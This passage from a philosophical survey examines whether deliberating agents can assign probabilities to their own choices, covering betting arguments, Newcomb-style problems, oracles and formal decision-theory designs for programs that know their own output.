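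- A bet that costs 94 and pays 100 has a net gain of 6. Taking it and doing A brings 11, which is better than 10, so the person accepts at a rate of 0.94.
- A bet that costs 1 and pays 5 has a net gain of 4. Taking it and doing A brings only 9, so the person refuses at a rate of 0.20.

Suppose someone pays 94 for a bet that returns 100 if they choose A, but refuses to pay 1 for a bet that returns 5 if they choose A. Accepting the first bet should mean they think A at least 94% likely, and refusing the second should mean they think it at most 20% likely. No probability fits both responses. Spohn concludes that people have no betting rates for their own present options, and therefore no probabilities for them.

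Liu and Price show in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that the same thing happens in the betting model Frank Ramsey set out in 1926. If someone is deciding whether to accept a gamble, a side bet on their accepting it just adds a prize to that option. Their response to the side bet may reveal what they want, but not what they expect to do.

Rabinowicz found that Spohn's argument tacitly assumes the person pays 94 because they are certain that they will then do A. If they did B after all, they would get 10 and lose the 94. If p is the probability that they follow through, accepting the bet has an expected value of 11p − 84(1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is above about 0.989. Someone who is 95% sure of following through expects 6.25 and should refuse, even though winning the bet would bring a net gain of 6.

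The person needs to be certain that they will choose rationally. Being certain that they control whether they do A isn't enough, because they might still decide on B after taking the bet. But someone who is certain that they will choose rationally, and can work out which option is rational, is also certain which option they will take. The weak thesis rules this out, so Spohn's argument for the strong thesis works only if the weak one is false. This looks like a decisive objection to the argument as it stands.

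Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by assuming only that the person thinks they would probably follow through. Before anyone offers the bet, they are unlikely to do A. Offering them a gain of 6 for doing A makes them likely to do it, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

This version may prove too much, since a bet on what someone will do next week can also give them a new reason to do it. One could avoid this by imagining that the person forgets the bet as soon as they make it. The bet would then not affect their motives next week, and it could measure what they expected to do. But if they choose the bet and the action at the same moment, they can't forget the bet before they act.

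Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing between. But he argues that they may still have probabilities for those options, because a probability measures strength of belief, and bets are only one way of finding out how strong a belief is. In Hájek's example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake. He still has an opinion about whether he will sleep, even though offering him the bet would not reveal it.

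A more elaborate kind of bet might still measure the probability. Suppose a person commits to a bet on A, with a price of 30 and a prize of 100, without any idea whether they will buy it or sell it. The commitment gives them no new motive to do A or avoid it. If their probability for A is 0.3, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. If it is 0.5, selling loses 20 on average. A person who goes by the worse of the two expected values will therefore accept only if their probability is exactly 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about which side of a bet they will have to take, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty give different results. The example shows only that a probability for one's own choice could be connected in some way with betting.

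### Certain to choose well

Levi's argument uses a bet on the better option. Suppose the person can buy, for 99, a bet that pays 100 if they do B. They now have four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do B | 11 | 10 |
| Do A | −94 | 5 |

The person does best by taking the bet and doing B. The same holds at any price below 100, and at 100 they lose nothing by taking it. The fair betting rate for B is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the person is certain to do B, and the weak thesis then implies that A is not an option for them.

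The same reasoning applies to every choice. Only the best options would be left, so a principle of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid this result, he gives up assigning probabilities to one's own options.

Rabinowicz replies that the person is willing to take the bet and do B together, but this doesn't mean they are willing to take the bet on its own. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but they won't want to accelerate if they are unsure whether they will change lanes.

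In 2007, in a collection for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, Levi answered that there is no room for such doubts. Taking the bet and doing B is one of the person's options, and having an option means being sure that it will happen if one chooses it. One can consider the bet alone only when the person has stopped deliberating between A and B and is waiting to see which they do. They may well have a probability for each act then.

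By this point, the two disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levi says that his argument always depended on equating probabilities with betting rates. He also grants that a person could coherently assign probabilities to their own options, as long as these did not determine the expected value of bets. He would consider such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon", which is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody can have them.

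Hájek questions a different step. A person may be certain that they will choose rationally without knowing which option is the rational one. They deliberate to find out, and until they finish, the worse option is still a serious possibility. Levi could restrict his argument to ideal reasoners who see the best option immediately, but they don't need to deliberate. In Hájek's phrase, it would then be rationality that "crowds out deliberation". This seems the best reply to Levi, and it also applies to programs that are not logically omniscient.

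### Two ways to ask what one will do

Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the action they like most, however likely they are to choose it, so the probability has no role in the decision. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees with this much and gives the example of someone who expects to stay in bed. If they took the expectation as a reason to get up, they would become less likely to stay in bed, and the reason would disappear. It can't be a reason to stay in bed either, because they can still overturn the prediction. The decision theorist James Joyce defends assigning probabilities to one's own actions, but he too considers it a fallacy to infer "I should do it" from "I am likely to do it".

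Even if such probabilities are useless, it isn't clear why they should disappear. Suppose someone's past dinners make them 70% sure at noon that they will order red wine tonight. When they open the wine list, they remember the same evidence and have learned nothing against it. According to the strong thesis, they have to give up the 70% estimate while they choose. Rabinowicz adds that the estimate might be useful, since a person can save time by giving less thought to an option that looks poor and they are unlikely to take.

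A milder reading of the strong thesis avoids this difficulty. A person can switch between predicting and deciding but can't do both at once. They can still use the 70% when they predict, but they set it aside when they decide. The philosopher Howard Sobel commented to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion. It would be odd to say that the question had created it. On the milder reading, the thesis concerns what a person may use in deciding and leaves open what they believe. Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, similarly describes the thesis as the view that when people deliberate, they should disregard evidence about what they are likely to do.

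Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain why the two activities might exclude each other. They draw on Richard Moran's idea that first-person questions are "transparent". If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. If someone asks what you are about to do, you think about what is worth doing. In their example, a guesthouse owner asks a guest what they want for breakfast today and whether they expect to want toast tomorrow. The guest can answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. But if the owner asks whether the guest will have toast today and whether the guest expects to order toast today, the second question repeats the first.

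Liu and Price also doubt that it is strange for someone to temporarily lack a probability. A detective who is 75% sure that the butler did it may learn something new at lunch, spend the afternoon thinking about it, and have no settled view until teatime. They concede that the detective's old estimate may survive as a record, and that a phone could predict what its owner will do while the owner is still deciding. But they argue that whether either counts as the person's own probability is largely a matter of terminology.

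Hájek raises a harder case for Liu and Price. Someone spends weeks choosing between two job offers, and halfway through, one university raises its salary offer by $10,000. The person now seems more likely to take that job, and knows it, but hasn't decided. Liu and Price can allow for this, because they accept probabilities that come from a person's own tentative deliberation and exclude only those that come from studying oneself as an outsider would. But this position is much weaker than the strong thesis as Rabinowicz stated it.

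### What the strong thesis would cost

In Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, the value of an action depends on probabilities conditional on that action, which are undefined if the action has no probability. Spohn suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that a person could know how likely each consequence is given an action without assigning the action a probability. Rabinowicz and Levi think that evidential decision theory can survive in this form.

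A more serious difficulty is that the strong thesis also rules out probabilities for other events linked to the choice. In Newcomb's problem, suppose a person thinks the second box has a 99% chance of being full if they take only that box and a 1% chance if they take both. If they also think it has a 60% chance of being full overall, then their probability x of taking one box must satisfy 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.6, so x is about 0.602. Under the strong thesis they can't have a probability for their own choice, so they can't have one for the box being full either. In Hájek's example, his wife will worry exactly when he goes on holiday to Iraq, so the thesis implies that he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

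This threatens causal decision theory, on which an action's value depends on what it would cause, not on what it merely indicates. The theory requires probabilities for facts that the action can't affect, such as the contents of the boxes. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the second box contains, but in other problems the answer depends on those probabilities. Levi welcomes this result and thinks it counts against both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory. Someone who finds either theory plausible could as easily take it as a reason to reject the strong thesis.

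Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that all the players are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. Each player then knows that they will play rationally, so if they can work out that a move is irrational, they know they won't make it. This contradicts even the weak thesis. Rabinowicz, following Schick, thinks this is easy to repair, because it is usually enough for each player to believe that the others are rational and that the others believe the same of them.

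Another standard assumption is that players assign the same prior probabilities to every combination of moves. Each player therefore assigns probabilities to their own moves, which the strong thesis forbids. Robert Aumann used this assumption in 1987 to argue that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which they coordinate by responding to signals. Rabinowicz did not know whether the argument would work without this assumption.

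### A decision that needs the probability

In some problems, the probability a person assigns to their own action bears directly on what the action would cause. Joyce (2009) discusses one such case, Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. You have a gun aimed at the wicked King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that makes people's hands shake, so they miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, but they never miss.

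At first, shooting looks better, because its expected value, 10 minus 20 times the probability of the lesion, is 4. But you initially gave yourself only a 28% chance of shooting. Noticing that shooting looks better makes you more likely to shoot, which is evidence of the lesion and so makes shooting look worse. If you were certain you would shoot, the probability of the lesion would be 75% and shooting would be worth −5. If you were certain you would not, the probability would be 12.5% and shooting would be worth 7.5. Being certain of either choice therefore gives you a reason to make the other.

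Joyce thinks you should act on your estimates only after taking into account everything you know about what your actions would cause, including what you have learned about your inclinations. Here the estimates stop changing when the probability of the lesion is 50% and both actions are worth 0. At that point, he thinks, you may rationally do either. Your probability of shooting is then 40% if you hold fixed how strongly the lesion affects shooting, or 60% if you hold fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion. Joyce leans towards 40% but has no conclusive argument for it.

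This is a strong counterexample to the claim that such probabilities have no role. It also favours the weak thesis, because you can't settle on a probability of 0 or 1 here without undermining the choice. Spohn replied to a similar case from Rabinowicz that decision theory doesn't describe how deliberation unfolds, and that nobody has an adequate theory of that. But in Murder Lesion, someone who leaves out their own inclinations misjudges the value of shooting, whether or not correcting the mistake counts as part of decision theory.

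### Choices still to come

Ordinary planning often requires people to predict their own later choices. Rabinowicz gives an example with two players. The first can stop the game, giving each player 9, or continue. If the first continues, the second can stop, leaving both with 0, or hand the move back. The first player then chooses between 10 for each and 0 for each. Even if the second player is certain to hand the move back, the first should continue only if more than 90% sure of picking the 10 at the end. Schick would extend the weak thesis to such future choices, but Levi would not.

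White asks when it is responsible to rely on predictions like these. Suppose you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day but expect you'll say something cruel. The best plan is to phone and be kind, and nothing prevents you from doing so. If you won't be kind, though, it is better not to phone. White thinks it can be right to take the prediction into account, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage their faults. But people shouldn't use their expected bad behaviour as an excuse to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better people.

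### When an oracle foretells the choice

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow (2022) considers people who know about a future event because the event itself caused their belief. An oracle, who sees the future as others see the present, tells them about it. How they should use this information depends on whether their choice affects the event.

Suppose your choice doesn't influence how a fair coin lands. Someone offers you a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, but an oracle says it will land tails. You should refuse. On some versions of causal decision theory, you should accept, because the chance of heads if you bet is still 50%, which gives the bet an expected value of $25. Gallow corrects this by holding fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence, including how the coin lands.

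The choice may also affect the event. A pauper going into battle can spend their life savings on armour, which raises their chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells them that they will survive. If they then buy the armour, they would probably have died without it, so the prediction doesn't make it unnecessary. If they don't buy it, they survive anyway and the armour would have been a waste.

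If the pauper values survival at 10 and their savings at 1, and b is the probability that they will buy the armour, then buying is worth 9 + b and not buying is worth 11 − 9b. Buying is better if b is above 1/5 and worse if b is below. Under causal decision theory, the better choice is therefore whichever one the pauper is confident enough of making. Gallow thinks this dependence on self-prediction is a fault in the theory, but that foreknowledge doesn't create it, because ordinary predictions can produce it too.

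The oracle may also predict your choice itself, telling you that you will take $1 when you could have $100. You are then in a position very close to that of the agent that has proved it will take the $5. Gallow says you should take the $100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what either choice would bring you, and "we should distinguish between being known and being inevitable". Knowing that you will sleep through an important meeting doesn't make it reasonable to stay in bed. As you reach for the $100, you should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered the prophecy. Deliberating well can destroy your knowledge of what you will choose, so you shouldn't take that knowledge for granted while you deliberate.

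Under Reuben Stern's rival theory, you hold the foreknowledge fixed. If the oracle says you will take the $100, you have to ask what would happen if you took only the $1 while it remained true that you took only the $100. Gallow points out that it is unclear what value this could have, so it is hard to show, on this theory, even that the $1 is the worse choice. The programs had the same difficulty in evaluating an action they had already ruled out.

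A program can't treat a proof quite as Gallow treats a prophecy, since a valid proof in a sound theory can't be wrong. But if someone always takes the $100, whatever they hear, an accurate oracle can never prophesy that they will take the $1. The chicken rule protects a program in much the same way. The person, however, only has to keep comparing $1 with $100 after hearing the prophecy, and needs no special rule for defying predictions.

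## Agents that know their action and still deliberate

If a program could keep comparing its actions after proving what it will return, as the person who hears the prophecy can, it would not need to be ignorant of its output.

### A million dollars in plain view

A variant of Newcomb's problem lets the agent know its action before it chooses. Both boxes are transparent, and one of them holds $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the million there. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take only that box, because otherwise the box would be empty.

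Decision theories still differ on what this agent should do. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot remove money that is already there. Evidential decision theory cannot assign a value to taking both, because the agent gives that action probability 0. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the value is defined, and evidential decision theory also recommends both boxes, because the agent can see that they hold $1,001,000. Functional decision theory recommends one box, based on what would follow if the agent's decision procedure returned a different output.

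In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, sets out its supporters' argument. Supporters judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who have it, and agents who take one box do better. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, an agent that would take only the full box averages about $990,000, while one that would take both averages $11,000.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong doubts that the perfect version poses a real question. Only one action is consistent with what the agent sees, so on a literal reading "What should it do?" has a trivial answer. A commenter replied with an example in which a predictor cooks a meal chosen from those it predicts its guest will eat. A guest who finds something horrible on the plate can infer that they will eat it. But someone who reasons "I am going to eat this, so I may as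 well" will get a horrible meal. It is better to be a guest who would refuse, because the predictor never serves that guest one.

The example seems to show that an agent can have good reason to consider an action it knows it won't take. Demski's *coherent care* gives a more formal account of how this can make sense. A decision procedure is a function that takes a state of belief and a set of options and returns an action. A decision problem can run that function on several states of belief, including some that never arise. The predictor can therefore find out what an agent would do on seeing a full box even if the agent never sees one.

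Demski also wants any fair test of a decision procedure to give the procedure accurate beliefs. On one precise version of this requirement, the agent must assign probability 0 to any action it will not choose. This contradicts the weak thesis about deliberation, on which no option may have probability 0. Demski acknowledges that it also leaves evidential decision theory, unless modified, unable to evaluate the rejected actions. A commenter on the essay objects that taking both boxes should not count as an available action if the predictor is perfect.

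### Knowing and using

In 2012, gRR and Nesov argued on LessWrong about whether a program could know its action in this way. They were discussing Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which a powerful agent can work out what a weaker predictor has done. gRR thought the trouble arose because the agent knew the prediction and also had "free will", meaning it had not proved its decision before making it. Nesov proposed hiding the prediction from the agent. gRR wanted to let the agent prove its own decision instead, and compared the attempt to inventing a perpetual motion machine.

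Nesov replied that "knowing what the action is going to be is not a problem". An agent should choose an action because of its consequences, and things go wrong if it instead chooses the action to fulfil a prediction of what it will do.

gRR wasn't convinced. Suppose the agent proves that it will take one box. It can then prove that taking both pays $10 billion, since that conditional has a false antecedent. It therefore takes both, and its theory has proved something false. Nesov answered that if the theory is sound, this cannot happen. An agent that proves it will take one box must also prove something that makes it take one box, for instance that taking both loses $300.

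Nesov's answer fits an agent that acts on the first payoff it finds for each action, though such an agent bases its choice on a worthless estimate. An agent that collects every payoff, like Slepnev's 2010 agent, would also find the $10 billion, so it would never find the proof in time.

This exchange weakens the ignorance claim from "the agent must not know its output" to "the agent must not use its output in working out what each action leads to". The weaker condition still rules out the spurious proof about the two bills, but it is harder to build into a program that searches for proofs, because such a program can normally use anything it has proved in later proofs. The chicken rule ensures that there is no theorem about the output to use. Nesov defended the diagonal step on similar grounds, saying it makes it easier to prove that the agent chooses actions by their consequences.

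gRR wanted an agent that could have the theorem and leave it alone. It would work as follows:

1. List the calls in the universe's code to programs that take no input. For each, try to prove that it returns the same output as the agent.
2. Wherever this succeeds, replace the call with a blank.
3. Fill the blanks with each action in turn, run the universe, and return the action with the best result.

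In the two-bill problem, the only call is to the agent itself. Filling the blank with 5 gives 5 and filling it with 10 gives 10, so the agent takes the $10. This holds even if the agent has already proved what it will do, because the blank replaces the call that the theorem is about.

gRR expected the design to handle Agent Simulates Predictor too. The agent could simulate the predictor, learn the prediction, and still prove that the predictor's answer equals its own output. Both calls then become blanks. Filling them with "one box" gives $1,000,000 and filling them with "both boxes" gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

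Finding the calls is the difficult part. In an example from *Controlling Constant Programs*, the predictor runs a program that is written differently from the agent but has the same output. If the agent overlooks this program, taking both boxes always seems to earn $1,000 more. Another participant asked gRR what would happen if someone scrambled the universe's code so that it contained no recognisable calls, and gRR had no general answer.

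The participant also thought the design amounted to an older idea, in which the agent looks for any function that provably turns its action into the universe's result. Many functions qualify, and some can lead the agent to a bad choice. The agent might first find the function that returns $1,000 whatever the action. It would then see no reason to prefer one box and might take both, which would make the function correct. gRR suggested trying the candidate functions in every possible order and keeping the order that gave the best result. But the outcome would then depend on the order in which the agent tried the orders, and gRR withdrew the suggestion.

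### Supposing different code

Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) starts with a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken a different action, Y, but a world in which A returns Y contains a contradiction.

One way out is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot could compare conditionals about X and Y because it was unsure of its action when it chose. This is close to the ignorance claim. But, as Taylor points out, an observer with more computing power already knows what the robot will do, so for that observer every conditional about the other action is trivially true. The observer then has no good way to judge whether the robot chose well.

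Taylor preferred a second account, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy, and a program with a different policy is a different program. The robot would then have found that its code was something else, say B. Supposing "I take Y" therefore also means supposing that the code is B, which avoids the contradiction.

Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills has proved that its code, A, returns 5. To evaluate taking the $10, it imagines that it runs some program B that returns 10. The theorem about A doesn't apply to B, and the universe pays B $10. The agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10, so if its theory is sound, it could not have proved that A returns 5. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

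The account also fits the transparent boxes, where what the agent sees depends on its policy, much as the robot's discovery of its code does. If the agent supposes that it would take both boxes on seeing the million, it must also suppose that it doesn't see the million. The account therefore gives up the familiar assumption that what an agent observes can depend only on what it has done so far. Taylor accepts that this makes decision problems harder to analyse.

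The agent also has to specify the alternative program, B. A commenter observed that nothing singles out one choice of B, and Taylor agreed, adding that in most problems the choice makes no difference. Another commenter proposed a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea, but warned that writing special exceptions into the code might count as a "stupid" way to act, which a troll under a bridge could punish.

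Supposing that the agent runs B also means supposing that its programmers wrote B and that something led them to do so. Taylor expected this chain of causes to end in different laws of physics, initial conditions or random events.

Demski thought the chain could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the two bills many times, and going left has always paid 10 while going right paid 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this history. Worlds that contain such a program might be strange, with going right paying 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that its own world doesn't offer.

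Demski's more detailed version imagines programs with built-in exceptions, such as one that goes right whenever it has done so on at most a tenth of its turns. Suppose a program of this kind is in a world with very high rewards. Each time the agent's share of turns spent going right falls to a tenth, behaving like that program looks attractive, so the agent goes right again. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, so it averages at most about 9.5 a turn when it could average 10. Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

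Taylor replied that the rival approach requires us to imagine that a program which maximises money goes right and gets less, which is stranger than imagining that the agent isn't a pure maximiser. That seems a fair point about which supposition is more coherent, but it doesn't answer Demski's worry that coherent worlds can be irrelevant to the choice. Taylor also noticed a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, since the agent treats its choice as evidence about what sort of agent it is. In a later comment, Taylor still recommended the post but wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than it had seemed at the time.

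Meulemans and colleagues formalize a related idea. When their agent considers an action that its policy gives probability 0, it infers that some universe other than the true one governs the world. Its answer about the $10 is therefore only as reliable as the starting beliefs that determine which universe it infers.

### Forgetting on purpose

Leong proposes removing information until more than one action is possible again. An agent that knows it maximises money, and knows what the bills are worth, can only take the $10, so it has nothing to decide. Leong has it forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Each value of p describes a possible agent, with an average payoff of 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p dollars. The payoff is highest when p = 0, so the agent should take the $10. All the alternatives are consistent, and the agent doesn't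 need to explore.

In the transparent-box problem, Leong erases the fact that the second box is full. The comparison is then between agents who see the million and take one box and agents who see an empty box and leave with $1,000, so taking one box is better.

Sometimes the agent needs some of the self-knowledge that it would be natural to erase. Leong adds a later choice to the transparent boxes problem. After taking one box, the agent may choose between $1,000 and $2,000. After taking both, it may choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises money, it can no longer tell that it would pick the $10 million, so taking both boxes has no definite value. Leong's solution is for the agent to compare policies that cover all three choices. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000, while the best policy that starts with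 one box yields $1,002,000.

This handles the example, but Leong has no general rule for what to erase. The commenter with the dinner story argued that "forgetting" leaves so much unspecified that it hardly simplifies the problem. Saying that the right act of forgetting would give the right counterfactuals adds little to saying that the right counterfactuals would solve decision theory. Leong answered that the idea was at an early stage, and that consistent alternatives would at least be easier to justify than contradictory ones.

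They also disagreed about who does the forgetting. The commenter suspected that erasure was a tool for a theorist who judges the agent from outside, whereas the difficulty is that the agent has to judge for itself. Leong agreed that the outside view was the one of interest and thought it should come first, because we need to know what a good decision is before we write a program to make one. This order of research seems reasonable, but it means that we can't yet use erasure to build an agent, only to grade the one in front of the two bills.

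Leong later had doubts about the treatment of the transparent boxes. An agent that would take both boxes cannot see the million if the predictor is perfect and follows its stated rule, so any comparison has to relax one of these assumptions. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019), Leong suggests that people normally replace the claim that the agent sees a full box with the weaker claim that it either sees one or is simulated seeing one. This changes an assumption instead of erasing it, and Leong thinks only social convention makes the result count as the same problem.

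A reader responded with a short computer program in which an agent takes both boxes without contradiction. Leong answered that the program already relied on the relaxed reading, which was what needed a defence. The reader then agreed that they had no real dispute, since Leong was trying to justify what people already do.

### Pointing to the choice at hand

A post on LessWrong proposes a more mechanical design, in which the agent receives a pointer to itself and a label for the decision it is making. It can use these to build an altered agent that returns a given action at that decision and otherwise runs the original code. The universe takes an agent as input. The agent looks for proofs about what the universe returns for each altered agent, and takes the $5 only if it can prove that the altered agent that takes it gets more.

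With the two bills, one altered agent simply returns 5 and the other returns 10, and the universe provably pays them $5 and $10. A sound theory therefore cannot prove that the $5 is better, so the agent takes the $10 by default. Unlike the unsafe agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe, this agent never evaluates a conditional whose antecedent might be false, so a proof of its real output would not affect either payoff.

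The design extends to problems with several decisions. In one of the post's examples, the agent chooses twice and wins a prize only if the two choices match. When it considers changing the first choice, the pointer it passes on refers to the altered agent, so the second choice can respond to the change. If the pointer still referred to the original agent, the second choice would respond to the original first choice instead.

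A commenter's objection that this is basically causal decision theory is slightly too strong. Like causal decision theory, it changes the action and leaves alone everything that doesn't follow from the change. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs whichever agent the universe receives, the change also reaches the predictor, and the agent takes one box. If the predictor instead runs a differently written program with the same output, the change doesn't reach it, so the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, as gRR's agent would if it overlooked a copy.

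The post itself reports another failure, in a prisoner's dilemma against a program that can read the agent's code and cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. When the agent imagines cooperating, it constructs an altered version of itself that cooperates no matter what. The opponent would defect against that version, so the real agent concludes that cooperation is useless and defects, and the opponent then defects too. The design does not distinguish committing to an action in advance from reliably deciding on it, but this opponent responds differently to the two.

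### Leaving the output blank

These designs are open to the objection that they reintroduce ignorance in another form. gRR's agent replaces its output with a blank. The agent with the self-pointer uses a universe that would accept any agent. Taylor's agent treats its code as open, and Leong's forgets outright. Each compares its actions using a description that leaves out what it will do. A similar proposal numbers every decision and alters a copy of the agent at that number. A commenter thought that it worked by restoring the separation between the agent and its world. Leong instead compares the chicken rule to forgetting, describing it as a trick that lets people "act as though we've forgotten without forgetting".

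The objection is right about the comparison of actions. None of these designs evaluates the $10 on the premise that the agent takes the $5, and it is hard to see how one could do so and get a sensible answer. But the blank is in the description that the agent uses for the comparison, and the agent itself may know what belongs there. The agent with the self-pointer could spend an hour proving that it takes the $10 before it starts comparing the bills. The proof would be correct because of how the comparison was going to turn out, and the comparison would not use the proof. For such an agent, it doesn't matter whether the decision or the self-knowledge comes first in the derivation order.

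Knowing something about its output can even help an agent choose. gRR's agent has to prove that other programs return the same thing it does. Suppose one of those programs were a predictor whose answer the agent had already worked out. From "the predictor's answer is one box" and "the predictor's answer is the same as mine", the agent could prove its own action, and the chicken rule would then require it to take a different one. An agent that fills in blanks can know both facts without this problem.

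An agent that fills in blanks must know where the blanks go, so it loses an advantage of the chicken rule, which spares an agent from having to find its own copies. Functional decision theory similarly requires a map of which facts depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and nobody has a general method for drawing one.
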